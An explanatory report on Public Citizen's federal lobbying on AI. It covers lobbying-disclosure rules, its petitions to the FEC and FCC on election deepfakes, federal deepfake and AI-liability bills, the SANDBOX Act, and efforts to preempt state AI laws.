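# Public Citizen's federal lobbying on AI: deepfakes, company accountability and the preemption of state laws

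## Public Citizen and the rules for disclosing lobbying

Public Citizen is an American consumer-advocacy organisation based in Washington, D.C. Ralph Nader founded it in 1971, and it works through Congress, the courts and federal agencies on issues including drug safety, trade, climate and campaign finance. Since 2023 it has also lobbied on artificial intelligence, pressing for rules on deepfakes (realistic audio, images or video made or altered with AI) and for laws that hold AI companies responsible for harm their products cause. It has also fought preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, which could stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

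Reports filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) are the main public record of what an organisation spends on federal lobbying and who does the lobbying. The law requires organisations that lobby above a certain level to file a report every three months. These reports leave out a good deal, including some work that Public Citizen does often.

### The organisation and its AI staff

Public Citizen (2026) describes itself in its newsletter as a membership organisation that accepts no corporate or government grants and is funded by its supporters, foundations and publication sales. Lisa Gilbert and Robert Weissman lead it as co-presidents. Legally, it is two corporations with separate boards, and both co-presidents sit on each.

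Public Citizen, Inc. is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named for a section of the tax code, and may lobby freely. Public Citizen Foundation is a 501(c)(3), a charity. Donors to a charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return tax law limits how much the charity may lobby. *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2018), the chapter of the U.S. Code that contains the LDA, bars a 501(c)(4) that lobbies from receiving federal awards, grants or loans. This restriction has little effect on Public Citizen, which refuses government grants anyway.

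The Foundation is the larger of the two. Impala, a website that collects data on nonprofits, puts the 2024 budget of Public Citizen, Inc. at about $8.3 million and the Foundation's at about $15.7 million. The year given for the Foundation's budget is doubtful, because InfluenceWatch's *Public Citizen Foundation*, a profile on a website critical of the group, lists almost exactly that sum as the Foundation's expenses for 2022. The Foundation's audited accounts show assets of $44,968,379 at the end of September 2025, up from $35,761,953 a year before. Adding the two budgets together could count some money twice, because the Foundation also gives Public Citizen financial and administrative support, according to InfluenceWatch.

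J.B. Branch leads Public Citizen's AI work. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *J.B. Branch* lists him as AI governance and technology policy counsel in Congress Watch, a Public Citizen division that runs advocacy campaigns across many issues. He works there on AI accountability, data privacy, the safety of tech products and children's safety online. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard gives his title as Director of Federal AI Governance and Technology Policy and notes that he has testified before Congress. His post grew out of an older one, "Big Tech Accountability Advocate". Public Citizen's *Get to Know Cheyenne Hunt-Majer* (2022) introduced Hunt-Majer under that title, which Branch later held too.

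Other staff work on AI as part of broader jobs. Public Citizen's staff page lists Elizabeth Beavers as director of Congress Watch and Susan Harley as its managing director. A separate team, the Democracy Campaign, does some of the work on election deepfakes. Its co-director, Jonah Minkoff-Zern, has supported state efforts against them, and its organizing manager, Ilana Beller, works to pass legislation on democracy. Craig Holman lobbies Congress on ethics, lobbying and campaign-finance rules. The AI work therefore appears to be done by one specialist and several generalists, which matters because the law defines a lobbyist partly by how people divide their time.

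### Who has to register

The LDA applies one test to individuals and another to the organisation's spending. Under the statute, a lobbyist is a person who

- receives pay from a client for services that include more than one lobbying contact, and
- spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period.

An organisation that employs in-house lobbyists counts as its own client. A lobbying contact is an oral, written or electronic communication with a covered official about legislation, a regulation, a government programme or policy, or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the top ranks of political appointees and the most senior military officers. Most career civil servants are not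 covered. "Lobbying activities" include lobbying contacts and the planning, research and background work intended to support them.

A person must meet both conditions to count as a lobbyist. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which the Clerk of the House issues jointly with the Secretary of the Senate, gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for a client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. The other spends 25 percent but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much it earns. Likewise, a policy analyst who spends the whole quarter writing about AI bills but never speaks to a congressional office is not a lobbyist.

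Since January 1, 2025, an organisation that employs a lobbyist has been exempt from registering if its lobbying expenses stay at or below $16,000 a quarter and it expects them to stay there. The statute sets a base figure of $10,000, which officials adjust for inflation every four years. The next adjustment is due in 2029, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025). The limit applies to the whole organisation's lobbying expenses. If a trade association spends $8,500 on its one lobbyist's work and another $8,500 on a colleague who only supports that work, the total is $17,000 and the association must register.

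It has 45 days to register. It then files a report every quarter, even if it did no lobbying, until it formally ends its registration.

### What a quarterly report contains

The quarterly report, form LD-2, is due 20 days after the quarter ends. The filer sorts its lobbying under issue codes, three-letter labels such as CPI for the computer industry or CSP for consumer issues, safety and products. Under each code it lists:

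- the specific issues, with bill numbers and executive actions as far as practicable;
- the chambers of Congress and the federal agencies that its lobbyists contacted;
- the employees who acted as lobbyists on that subject.

According to the guidance, a bill number alone is not enough, because a reader should be able to tell from the report itself what the filer was lobbying about. But filers do not have to name the officials they spoke to, report how many meetings they had, or disclose whether they supported or opposed a bill.

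The quarterly report gives only a good-faith estimate of the organisation's total lobbying expenses, with no breakdown by issue, bill or lobbyist. This is the most serious limit of the filings for a group with as many causes as Public Citizen, because the same total covers AI, drug prices, trade deals and ethics rules. The report lists a bill the same way whether a lobbyist spent three weeks on it or mentioned it once in a phone call. Splitting the total evenly across issue codes, or by the share of bills that mention AI, would not give a meaningful figure for AI spending, because nothing in the law ties spending to either measure.

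The total also includes spending on people the report does not name. It must cover all staff time spent on lobbying, along with overhead, payments to outside lobbying firms and the lobbying share of any membership dues. A chief executive who flies to Washington for one meeting may fall well short of the 20 percent test and so not be named on the form, but under the guidance the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary still count as lobbying expenses.

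Filers also round any amount above $5,000 to the nearest $10,000, so an organisation that spends $14,900 reports $10,000, while one that spends $15,100 reports $20,000. A single report can therefore be out by as much as $5,000, and the four reports for a year by as much as $20,000. That is negligible for a company that spends millions, but it can be a sizeable part of a small nonprofit's total.

### Three methods of counting expenses

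Organisations with in-house lobbyists tick one of three boxes to show how they calculated their total lobbying expenses. Method A uses the LDA's definitions. Methods B and C use definitions from the tax code, so an organisation that already calculates its lobbying costs for the Internal Revenue Service does not have to do it twice.

| Method | Who may use it | State and grassroots lobbying | Lobbying of the federal executive branch |
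|---|---|---|---|
| A (LDA definitions) | Any organisation with in-house lobbyists | Left out | Contacts with all officials whom the LDA covers |
| B (tax code, section 6033(b)(8)) | Charities that report lobbying spending to the tax authorities | Included | Only where the aim is to influence legislation |
| C (tax code, section 162(e)) | Companies, trade associations and others that calculate lobbying costs under that section | Included | A narrower set of officials than under the LDA |

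Grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to put pressure on lawmakers, counts towards the total under Method C but not under Method A. An organisation that spends $40,000 in a quarter on meetings with congressional staff and $60,000 on advertisements asking voters to call their senators would report $40,000 under Method A and $100,000 under Method C. Under the guidance, filers who use the tax-code total may not subtract state or grassroots spending from it.

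Method B can also produce the lower figure. Method A counts the cost of pressing a covered agency official for a new regulation, while Method B excludes it unless the real aim is to influence legislation. A charity that spent the quarter asking an agency for a rule could therefore report less under Method B than another charity that did the same work and used Method A.

Congress knew about the mismatch early on, and the statute required the Comptroller General to study the differences by March 1997 and suggest ways to harmonise the definitions. Twenty-eight years later, the guidance still included a warning that the two systems do not match. A filer that chooses a tax-code method must use it for the whole calendar year but can change the next year. Anyone comparing totals between two organisations, or for one organisation over several years, first has to check which method box the filer marked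 on each report.

### What does not count as a lobbying contact

The statute lists nineteen kinds of communication that are not lobbying contacts, even when they reach a covered official and argue for a policy. Several are ordinary tools of an advocacy group:

- testimony before a congressional committee, subcommittee or task force, and written material for the public record of a hearing;
- written comments in a public proceeding, and replies to a Federal Register notice that invites comments;
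- written petitions for agency action that the agency must place on the public record;
- speeches, articles, publications and broadcasts for the general public;
- written answers to an official's request for specific information;
- requests for a meeting or for the status of a bill, provided they contain no attempt to influence the official;
- participation in a federal advisory committee.

The rest cover such things as answers to subpoenas, whistleblower disclosures and communications from churches. Much of the list makes sense for a disclosure law, since testimony, comments and petitions are already public. But a reader who wants to see a whole campaign has to check committee records and agency dockets as well as lobbying reports.

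An exempt communication can still be a lobbying *activity* if it supports a contact that is not exempt. If an employee prepares testimony and intends to use the same research in a meeting with a senator's office, the hours count in the 20 percent calculation and the cost counts in the total.

Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission, the agency that enforces federal campaign-finance law, for a rule on election deepfakes. The petition was not a lobbying contact because it was made in writing and on the public record. A group could file such a petition, persuade thousands of supporters to send comments, publish a study and have its expert testify at a hearing. If its registered lobbyist also made one call to a Senate office about a related bill that quarter, the group's report under Method A might show nothing of the campaign except that bill, on a single line, with the cost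 of the call included in the total.

Disclosure reports can also fail to show campaigns aimed at the public, in much the same way. Public Citizen, Accountable Tech and Americans for Responsible Innovation organised a petition against the AI moratorium, a proposed federal ban on state AI laws for a fixed number of years, according to a June 2025 Axios item carried in Accountable Tech's *In the News*. Gathering signatures is grassroots work, which Method A leaves out. Giving the petition to a congressional office with a request to vote no would be a lobbying contact. Methods B and C would include the cost of the signature drive in the total, but the report would not show what share of the total it was.

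### How well filers comply

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. For GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) the auditors drew 101 quarterly reports at random from 71,497 that filers had submitted for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. They interviewed the filers and asked for documents to back up each main entry. From the sample they estimated how often filers could support everything relevant they had reported:

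| Entry in the quarterly report | Share with full documentation |
|---|---|
| Income or expenses | 94% |
| Issue codes | 87% |
| Lobbying of the Senate | 84% |
| Lobbying of the House | 82% |
| Federal agencies lobbied | 81% |
| Individual lobbyists | 80% |

The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points, and up to 14 for the agencies, so the order of the lower rows means little. The law does not require filers to keep paperwork, so missing paperwork does not prove that an entry is false. About 2 percent of the reports with documents for the money gave a figure that differed from the documents by $10,000 or more. Smaller errors are more common. A year earlier, GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) estimated that 9 percent of documented reports contained rounding errors of less than $10,000.

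The 2026 review found the weakest compliance in the disclosure of lobbyists' earlier jobs as covered officials, which an estimated 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed. Nine of the 101 filers' reports were amended to correct omissions or other mistakes after the auditors got in touch.

None of the 101 reports came from Public Citizen, so the review is evidence about filers in general. The 94 percent rate means that most filers can support the figure they reported. GAO did not look for organisations that should have registered but never did, or test whether the reports covered all the lobbying that took place.

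Enforcement also tends to focus on missing forms. When a filer ignores a written notice for 60 days, the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House refer the case to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. For the filing years 2016 to 2025, that office received 12,391 referrals for missing quarterly or political contribution reports. Filers had resolved about 46 percent of them by December 2025. The LDA allows fines of up to $200,000 and, for corrupt violations, up to five years in prison, but officials reported no civil or criminal action under it against any lobbyist in 2025.

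## The campaign for rules on election and intimate deepfakes

Public Citizen first asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to regulate election deepfakes, and later also turned to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and Congress. Neither agency adopted the rule Public Citizen wanted, and most of the law on election deepfakes now comes from the states.

### Two petitions to the FEC

In May 2023 Public Citizen asked the FEC to clarify how an existing law against "fraudulent misrepresentation" applies to deceptive AI campaign ads. The FEC has six commissioners, three from each major party, and needs four votes to pass a rule. On June 22 the commissioners split 3–3 along party lines over whether to invite public comments, so the petition did not advance.

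Republican commissioner Allen Dickerson argued that the FEC had no jurisdiction and that Public Citizen should go to Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators' Scrutiny*. The Republicans also made the technical objection that the petition did not cite the regulation Public Citizen wanted changed, Common Dreams reported. Democrats on the commission replied that the FEC does not usually refuse to take comments, and that comments might have helped it decide whether it had authority.

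Public Citizen filed again on July 13, 2023, this time naming the regulation. It asked for a rule stating that candidates and their agents break the law if they fraudulently misrepresent an opponent through deliberately false AI-generated content. The rule would not apply to ads with a clear and conspicuous notice that the content was AI-generated and did not show real events.

On August 10 the commissioners voted unanimously to seek comments, and more than 2,000 came in. Members of both chambers of Congress circulated letters in support. Like the petition, the comments did not count as lobbying contacts.

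### Who is speaking in a deepfake

The law, 52 U.S.C. 30124, bans two kinds of impersonation. Candidates and their employees or agents may not pretend to act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Nobody may pretend to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money. Public Citizen relied on the first ban.

In its comment to the FEC, Public Citizen (2023) argued that a campaign that puts invented words in an opponent's mouth is speaking "for" that opponent. This argument is harder to make when a deepfake ad openly names its sponsor, and Public Citizen addressed that case with an example. If Candidate Jones hands out a leaflet claiming that Candidate Smith thinks the sun revolves around the earth, voters know that the claim comes from Jones. If Jones posts a fake video of Smith saying it, voters cannot tell from Jones's name on the account that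 the words are not Smith's, but they could tell from a notice that the video is a deepfake.

Public Citizen tested this theory against a narrow reading of the law by Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner. Goodman's four conditions were a false impression of who is speaking, the lack of an adequate disclosure, a message that a reasonable person would believe, and an intent to deceive. The group argued that a deceptive deepfake meets all four.

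Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024, thought that the law covers only lies about where a message comes from. In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, he drew on the agency's earlier cases. In the 2000 election, the campaign of Matta Tuchman, a Republican running for Congress in California, sent a letter criticizing the Democratic candidate under the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats. Only very small print on the back flap of the envelope showed the letter's real source, and the FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law. But in 1993 the agency saw no violation in a satirical Republican mailer that attributed false statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the real sender.

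The 1993 case is awkward for Public Citizen because it involved invented words with an honest disclaimer. But those words appeared in a printed satire, and none of the cases Cooksey described involved a realistic recording of a candidate's face or voice. The cases favour Cooksey's reading but do not settle the question.

Public Citizen also admitted that its rule would not cover outside groups. The rule would probably not have applied to several of the American deepfakes that Public Citizen later described to the FCC. A super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, posted fake videos of the congressional candidate Mark Walker. A political consultant used an imitation of President Biden's voice in robocalls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The clearest example of a federal candidate using a deepfake against a rival was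 an image of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, which came from Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign.

### Authority, expertise and free speech

Cooksey also argued that members of Congress would have had no reason to introduce several bills regulating AI in campaign ads if the FEC could already act. This inference is weak because some of those bills went well beyond the petition and covered anyone who distributes a deepfake, including the outside groups that Public Citizen had conceded were out of reach.

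Cooksey also thought that the FEC did not know enough about AI to write a good rule. It had not yet considered any enforcement matters or advisory opinions involving AI, and he described most of the concerns as theoretical. He argued that AI is not so different from older ways of faking media, and gave an example from 1950. Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated a composite photograph that appeared to show Senator Millard Tydings talking to a former leader of the American Communist Party. People quickly recognised the picture as a fake, but Tydings lost the election anyway. The episode suggests that exposing a fake may not undo the harm, though it cannot show that the photograph caused his defeat.

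Cooksey objected on constitutional grounds that a ban would restrict political speech because of its content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, so the government must show a compelling interest and use narrowly tailored means. Cooksey expected the rule to fail this test because less restrictive options existed, and he cited a Supreme Court passage that describes disclosure as one.

Public Citizen replied that the First Amendment does not protect fraud. A false statement can usually be answered with a true one, but a candidate who denies a convincing video is asking voters to distrust their own eyes and ears. The group also pointed out that its rule would not apply to parody that does not deceive voters, or to deepfakes with a prominent AI notice. The two sides were therefore closer on disclosure than they sounded. Cooksey's worry about parody is harder to answer, because officials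 would still have to decide which unlabelled jokes might fool a reasonable voter.

### What the FEC adopted instead

In August 2024 Cooksey moved to close the petition. The commissioners took it up on September 19. *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, by Torchinsky and Roberts, describes a vote of 3–1, with two abstentions, against writing a new rule. The commissioners then voted 5–1 for a notice disposing of the petition and for an interpretive rule. Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, cast the only vote against. The other two Democrats, Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, had helped write the compromise.

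In its interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), the Federal Election Commission (FEC) declared the law "technology neutral". Candidates who fraudulently pose as acting for an opponent break the law whether they use AI, a forged signature or an altered document. But the rule does not require labels on AI content or state that a deepfake of an opponent is a violation. It does not bind the FEC or the public and creates no new rights or duties. The agency chose to address particular technologies case by case.

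*Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard* (2024) welcomed the rule as the clarity people had asked for. In *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen objected that the FEC had settled a point nobody disputed and left the real question open. He added that the group would ask the agency to find violations when suitable examples appeared.

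The law firm Holtzman Vogel, which had filed a comment stressing how narrow the law is, went further than Weissman and told clients in *In Compliance* (2024) that the FEC had rejected Public Citizen's expansion of the law. The FEC did reject the petition, but the text of its interpretive rule supports Weissman on the narrower point that it never decided whether an unlabelled deepfake made by one candidate of another is fraudulent misrepresentation.

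Later cases have mainly shown the limits of the law. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee posted an ad with an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. The fake Schumer spoke the senator's real words about a government shutdown, according to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025). The same committee later shared an AI-generated video of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. Weissman called on it to take the video down and complained that the "AI generated" watermark was almost invisible. The committee is a party organisation, not a candidate, so the ban on damaging impersonation would apply to it only if it acted as a candidate's agent. Even the rule that Public Citizen sought in 2023 might not have covered these ads.

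### The FCC's labelling proposal

In July 2024 the FCC, which regulates broadcasting, voted along party lines to propose that radio and television stations, along with many cable and satellite services, announce on air when a political ad contains AI-generated content and record this in their public files on political advertising. According to the Federal Register (2024), the proposal would cover ads about issues as well as candidates, in state and federal races, and would not ban anything. It would not cover ads that appear only online.

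Public Citizen strongly supported the plan but thought the FCC had defined AI-generated content too broadly. Editing software increasingly includes AI, so a broad definition could put a label on almost every ad and make the labels useless. The group proposed labeling only material that AI had completely or primarily generated, or significantly edited. It based this on the policies of social media companies, including Meta, which had cut back its most prominent labels after users objected to seeing "Made with AI" on lightly retouched images. Public Citizen also wanted the announcement at the start of an ad, so that viewers would know what they were watching.

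Public Citizen also asked the FCC to declare formally that an AI label does not count as censorship under the federal law that forbids broadcasters to censor candidates' ads. It argued that, without such a ruling, the law was preempting state rules for broadcasters and discouraging stations from demanding labels even on ads they knew were deceptive.

Brendan Carr, then a Republican member of the FCC, voted against the proposal. Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, called it a last-minute change that echoed an initiative of the Democratic National Committee. He also argued that the agency could require political ads to disclose only who had paid for them. The free-speech group FIRE argued that the FCC lacked the power to adopt the rule, and the FEC also disputed the FCC's jurisdiction.

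The FCC did not adopt the labels before the 2024 election, and Carr became its chairman in January 2025. As of June 2026, federal law still did not regulate deepfakes in political ads, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). In October 2026, the FCC was considering a request to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

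### The bills in Congress

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would fill the largest gap in the FEC petition. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it with Republican and Democratic colleagues in September 2023 as S. 2770. It would prohibit anyone, including a super PAC or a private citizen, from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The bill exempts satire and parody, as well as news coverage that makes clear the material is false or of doubtful authenticity. A candidate shown in a deepfake could sue for damages and ask a court to stop its distribution.

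The Senate Rules Committee approved the bill in 2024, and House members introduced a companion, H.R. 8384. Neither reached a floor vote before that Congress ended. Klobuchar reintroduced the Senate bill in 2025 as S. 1213, but it had not become law by June 2026.

Public Citizen's connection with the bill shows more in its general demands than in any documented work on the text. Klobuchar was one of the members of Congress who circulated letters for the FEC petition. A month after she introduced S. 2770, Public Citizen told the FEC that outside groups should be addressed by broader legislation already before Congress, but did not name a bill. By 2026 it was calling on Congress to ban deceptive political deepfakes and require prominent labels on AI-generated content, according to Common Dreams.

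Congress has done more about intimate deepfakes, which are sexual images or videos of real people that someone has made or altered with AI without their consent. Three bills take different approaches:

- The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and the removal duty took effect a year later.
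- The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who make or share intimate deepfakes of them. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not act before the Congress ended. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026 and sent it to the House.
- The Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, which Representative Joseph Morelle introduced in 2023, combined criminal penalties with a right to sue. It expired with that Congress in January 2025.

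Public Citizen's filings with the FEC and the FCC concern only elections. They are not evidence that it supported, opposed or helped to write any of these three bills, and its general work on deepfakes is not enough reason to credit it with the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

### State laws and the courts

In January 2024 Public Citizen and Common Cause, another advocacy group, petitioned election officials in Alabama, Louisiana and Wisconsin to apply existing state laws to deepfakes, much as Public Citizen had asked the FEC to do. Public Citizen (2024) had also written a model law for state legislators and set up a tracker of state bills. At that point five states regulated deepfakes in election ads: California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas and Washington.

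The number of states with such laws then rose quickly. The FCC counted eleven in its 2024 proposal, which was too low because it left out New York, whose law dates to April 2024, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. By June 2026 Wiley's lawyers counted more than 30, most of which require disclaimers. Public Citizen may have influenced some of these laws through its model text and its work with legislators, but the increase doesn't show how much. Federal preemption could now threaten these laws.

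State laws on election deepfakes also face First Amendment challenges. California's AB 2839, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed two days before the FEC vote, made it illegal to knowingly distribute certain deceptive election media within 120 days before an election. It allowed satire and parody only with a disclosure. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota refused to suspend that state's law because one challenger lacked standing and the other had waited too long to seek an order.

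The California decision supports part of Cooksey's warning, since the judge applied strict scrutiny and found the law too broad. But AB 2839 covered far more speakers than the FEC petition did, and it required labels even on satire. A rule confined to candidates who deliberately pass off a fake recording of an opponent as real would have a better chance in court. But it would not cover the super PACs, party committees and private citizens behind many of the deepfakes Public Citizen has complained about.

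## The campaign for AI liability and against federal preemption

Most deepfake laws apply to the people who make or spread the fakes. Public Citizen also wants the companies that build AI to be liable for harm their products cause, and states to remain free to pass their own AI laws. Protecting state laws became urgent in 2025, when Republicans in Congress and then the White House began trying to override them.

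### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) as S. 2937 on September 29, 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue over a harmful chatbot much as they can over a faulty car. Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue in federal court over death, injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress.

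A developer could be liable on four grounds:

- it failed to take reasonable care in designing the system;
- it failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer took all possible care.

"Design" includes the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning and any unexpected behaviour by the system. To prove a defective design, a claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the risk. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm, for example, the family might argue that the company could have trained it to end such conversations, and that the company gave no adequate warning. The company would struggle to reply that the danger was obvious, because the bill presumes that risks are not obvious to users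 under 18.

Deployers, the people or companies that use or operate an AI system, would generally be liable only if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it. But if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could recover damages from the deployer instead. Companies could not use contracts or terms of service to waive these rights. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections.

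The bill would also apply to harm from before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterwards. The National Law Review warned that this raises due process and fairness concerns. The bill's definition of an AI system is also weak because it covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, which could include a simple credit-scoring formula as well as a chatbot.

Hawley argues for the bill by saying that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and that AI should be no different. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists twelve endorsers, including Encode AI and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, but not Public Citizen. Ten weeks later, in *From Principles to Policy*, Branch (2025) told a House committee on Public Citizen's behalf that companies must bear responsibility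 when their AI products injure people. The testimony does not mention the AI LEAD Act, which would put that principle into law.

### The SANDBOX Act

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules while a regulator watches. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced S. 2750, a bill to create a federal AI sandbox. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* describes the sandbox as a way to launch new technology without being held back by outdated or inflexible federal rules.

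Under the plan described in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026), a company would ask for a waiver from specific federal regulations, and the responsible agencies would weigh the risks and the company's plans to reduce them. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whose decision would be final. A waiver would last up to two years and could be renewed four times, for a maximum of ten years. OSTP would also send Congress an annual list of regulations to repeal or amend, which Congress could approve by simple majority votes without a filibuster.

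Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* objected that the bill would let companies experiment on the public. Its more specific complaints were that OSTP could overrule the agency that knows the subject, and that a waiver would take effect automatically if an agency missed a 90-day deadline.

In December about 80 organisations, including Public Citizen, signed a letter from the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025) opposing the bill. They pointed out that agencies would have to seek advice from industry and technical experts but not from people whom a product might harm. Companies with a waiver would only have to tell consumers that the product might not work as intended, that it could expose them to certain risks, and where to complain. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, also opposed the bill in a letter by Calemine (2025).

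Cruz told a Senate hearing that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). This is only partly true, because as Kraus reads the bill, it could waive practically any federal agency's regulations, including ones Congress ordered the agency to write. But it could not waive statutes, rescind state laws or change consumers' existing rights to sue. On that reading, Branch was wrong to tell Congress that the bill would preempt state protections.

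A waiver might, for example, affect people who apply for credit. The US Chamber of Commerce has asked the government to relax a requirement that lenders explain why they rejected an application for credit. Some AI models are hard to explain, so the requirement limits their use. Without it, lenders could use more kinds of AI, but rejected applicants would find it harder to spot a mistake or discrimination.

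### Branch's testimony to the House

Branch testified before the House Financial Services Committee on December 10, 2025. Testimony to Congress does not count as a lobbying contact. Most of Branch's testimony dealt with state AI laws, civil rights, workers and financial risk, but one section criticised the SANDBOX Act and a second sandbox bill, H.R. 4801, by the committee's chairman, French Hill.

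Hill's bill would let financial firms propose AI test projects, with an "alternative compliance strategy" in place of existing rules. Once a firm's main regulator agreed, no other financial regulator could enforce the waived rules. The main regulator would have 120 days to decide and could extend the deadline once. If it still had not decided by then, the proposal would count as approved. Annual reports to Congress could not name the firms that took part.

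Branch's own proposals covered much more ground:

- Developers should test AI systems for discriminatory effects before release, and both regulators and the people affected should be able to examine how a system reaches its decisions.
- Companies should be responsible for discriminatory, dangerous or injurious results, even when a machine made the decision.
- Congress should write enforceable rules for each sector and pay for more technical expertise at the agencies.
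- Federal law should set minimum protections and let states go further.
- AI policy should protect job quality, and households should not have to subsidise the power supply of data centres.
- Taxpayers should not bail out AI companies or their investors if an investment bubble bursts.

These are principles for legislation, and Branch left most of the details open in the testimony, including how large a discriminatory effect would have to be before a company could not release a system, and who would check the company's tests. The criticism of Hill's bill is more precise. Its strongest point is that an agency short of staff could approve a risky project by failing to finish its review before the deadline.

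### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into its version of H.R. 1, the budget measure known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws, including some already in effect. Public Citizen (2025) submitted a written statement on AI regulation to a House subcommittee that month, and in June the group helped organise a petition against the moratorium.

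Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then rewrote the provision to last five years and to exempt laws protecting children, artists and workers and laws against identity theft. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) called these exceptions meaningless, because another clause would block any state law that put an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems. The group also published a preliminary analysis of the state laws at risk.

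Public Citizen had a good objection to the burden clause. A company that disliked a child-safety law could have argued that the burden was undue, and nobody would have known whether the exception applied until a court decided. But Public Citizen went too far in claiming that the clause would undermine every state consumer protection law, since a law that placed little burden on AI companies might well have survived.

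On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Branch later described the vote as a bipartisan rebuke to the idea of shielding AI companies from accountability. The vote was a clear defeat for that text, but the margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption in general. Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, so at least one of the two who had just rewritten it must have voted to remove it. By September Cruz was saying that the moratorium would return, according to a Politico report that Branch cited.

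Branch also cited a Gallup poll in which 97 percent of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. This is strong evidence that people want regulation, but it doesn't show much about their views on preemption, because someone who wants rules might be happy for Congress rather than the states to set them.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 19 Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block the enforcement of state AI laws. Supporters hoped to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential. Branch objected that this would override state civil rights, consumer protection and child safety laws without hearings or public debate. Public Citizen also published a study of the tech industry's political spending during the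 negotiations. The preemption language was left out of the bill in early December.

Branch credited bipartisan opposition, which included Republicans outside Washington. Leaders in the Texas state senate wrote to Cruz and the state's other senator, John Cornyn, to oppose federal preemption, according to American Thinker's *Who gets to play in the AI sandbox?* (2025). They wanted to protect AI legislation that Texas had already passed. State lawmakers therefore had their own reasons to resist preemption, and neither defeat is evidence that Public Citizen influenced particular votes.

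### The executive order

A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked before the defence bill negotiations ended. Public Citizen published a legal analysis of the draft on November 21, and Branch told the House committee that such an order would be illegal. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 the day after the hearing.

The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from BEAD, a federal broadband programme.

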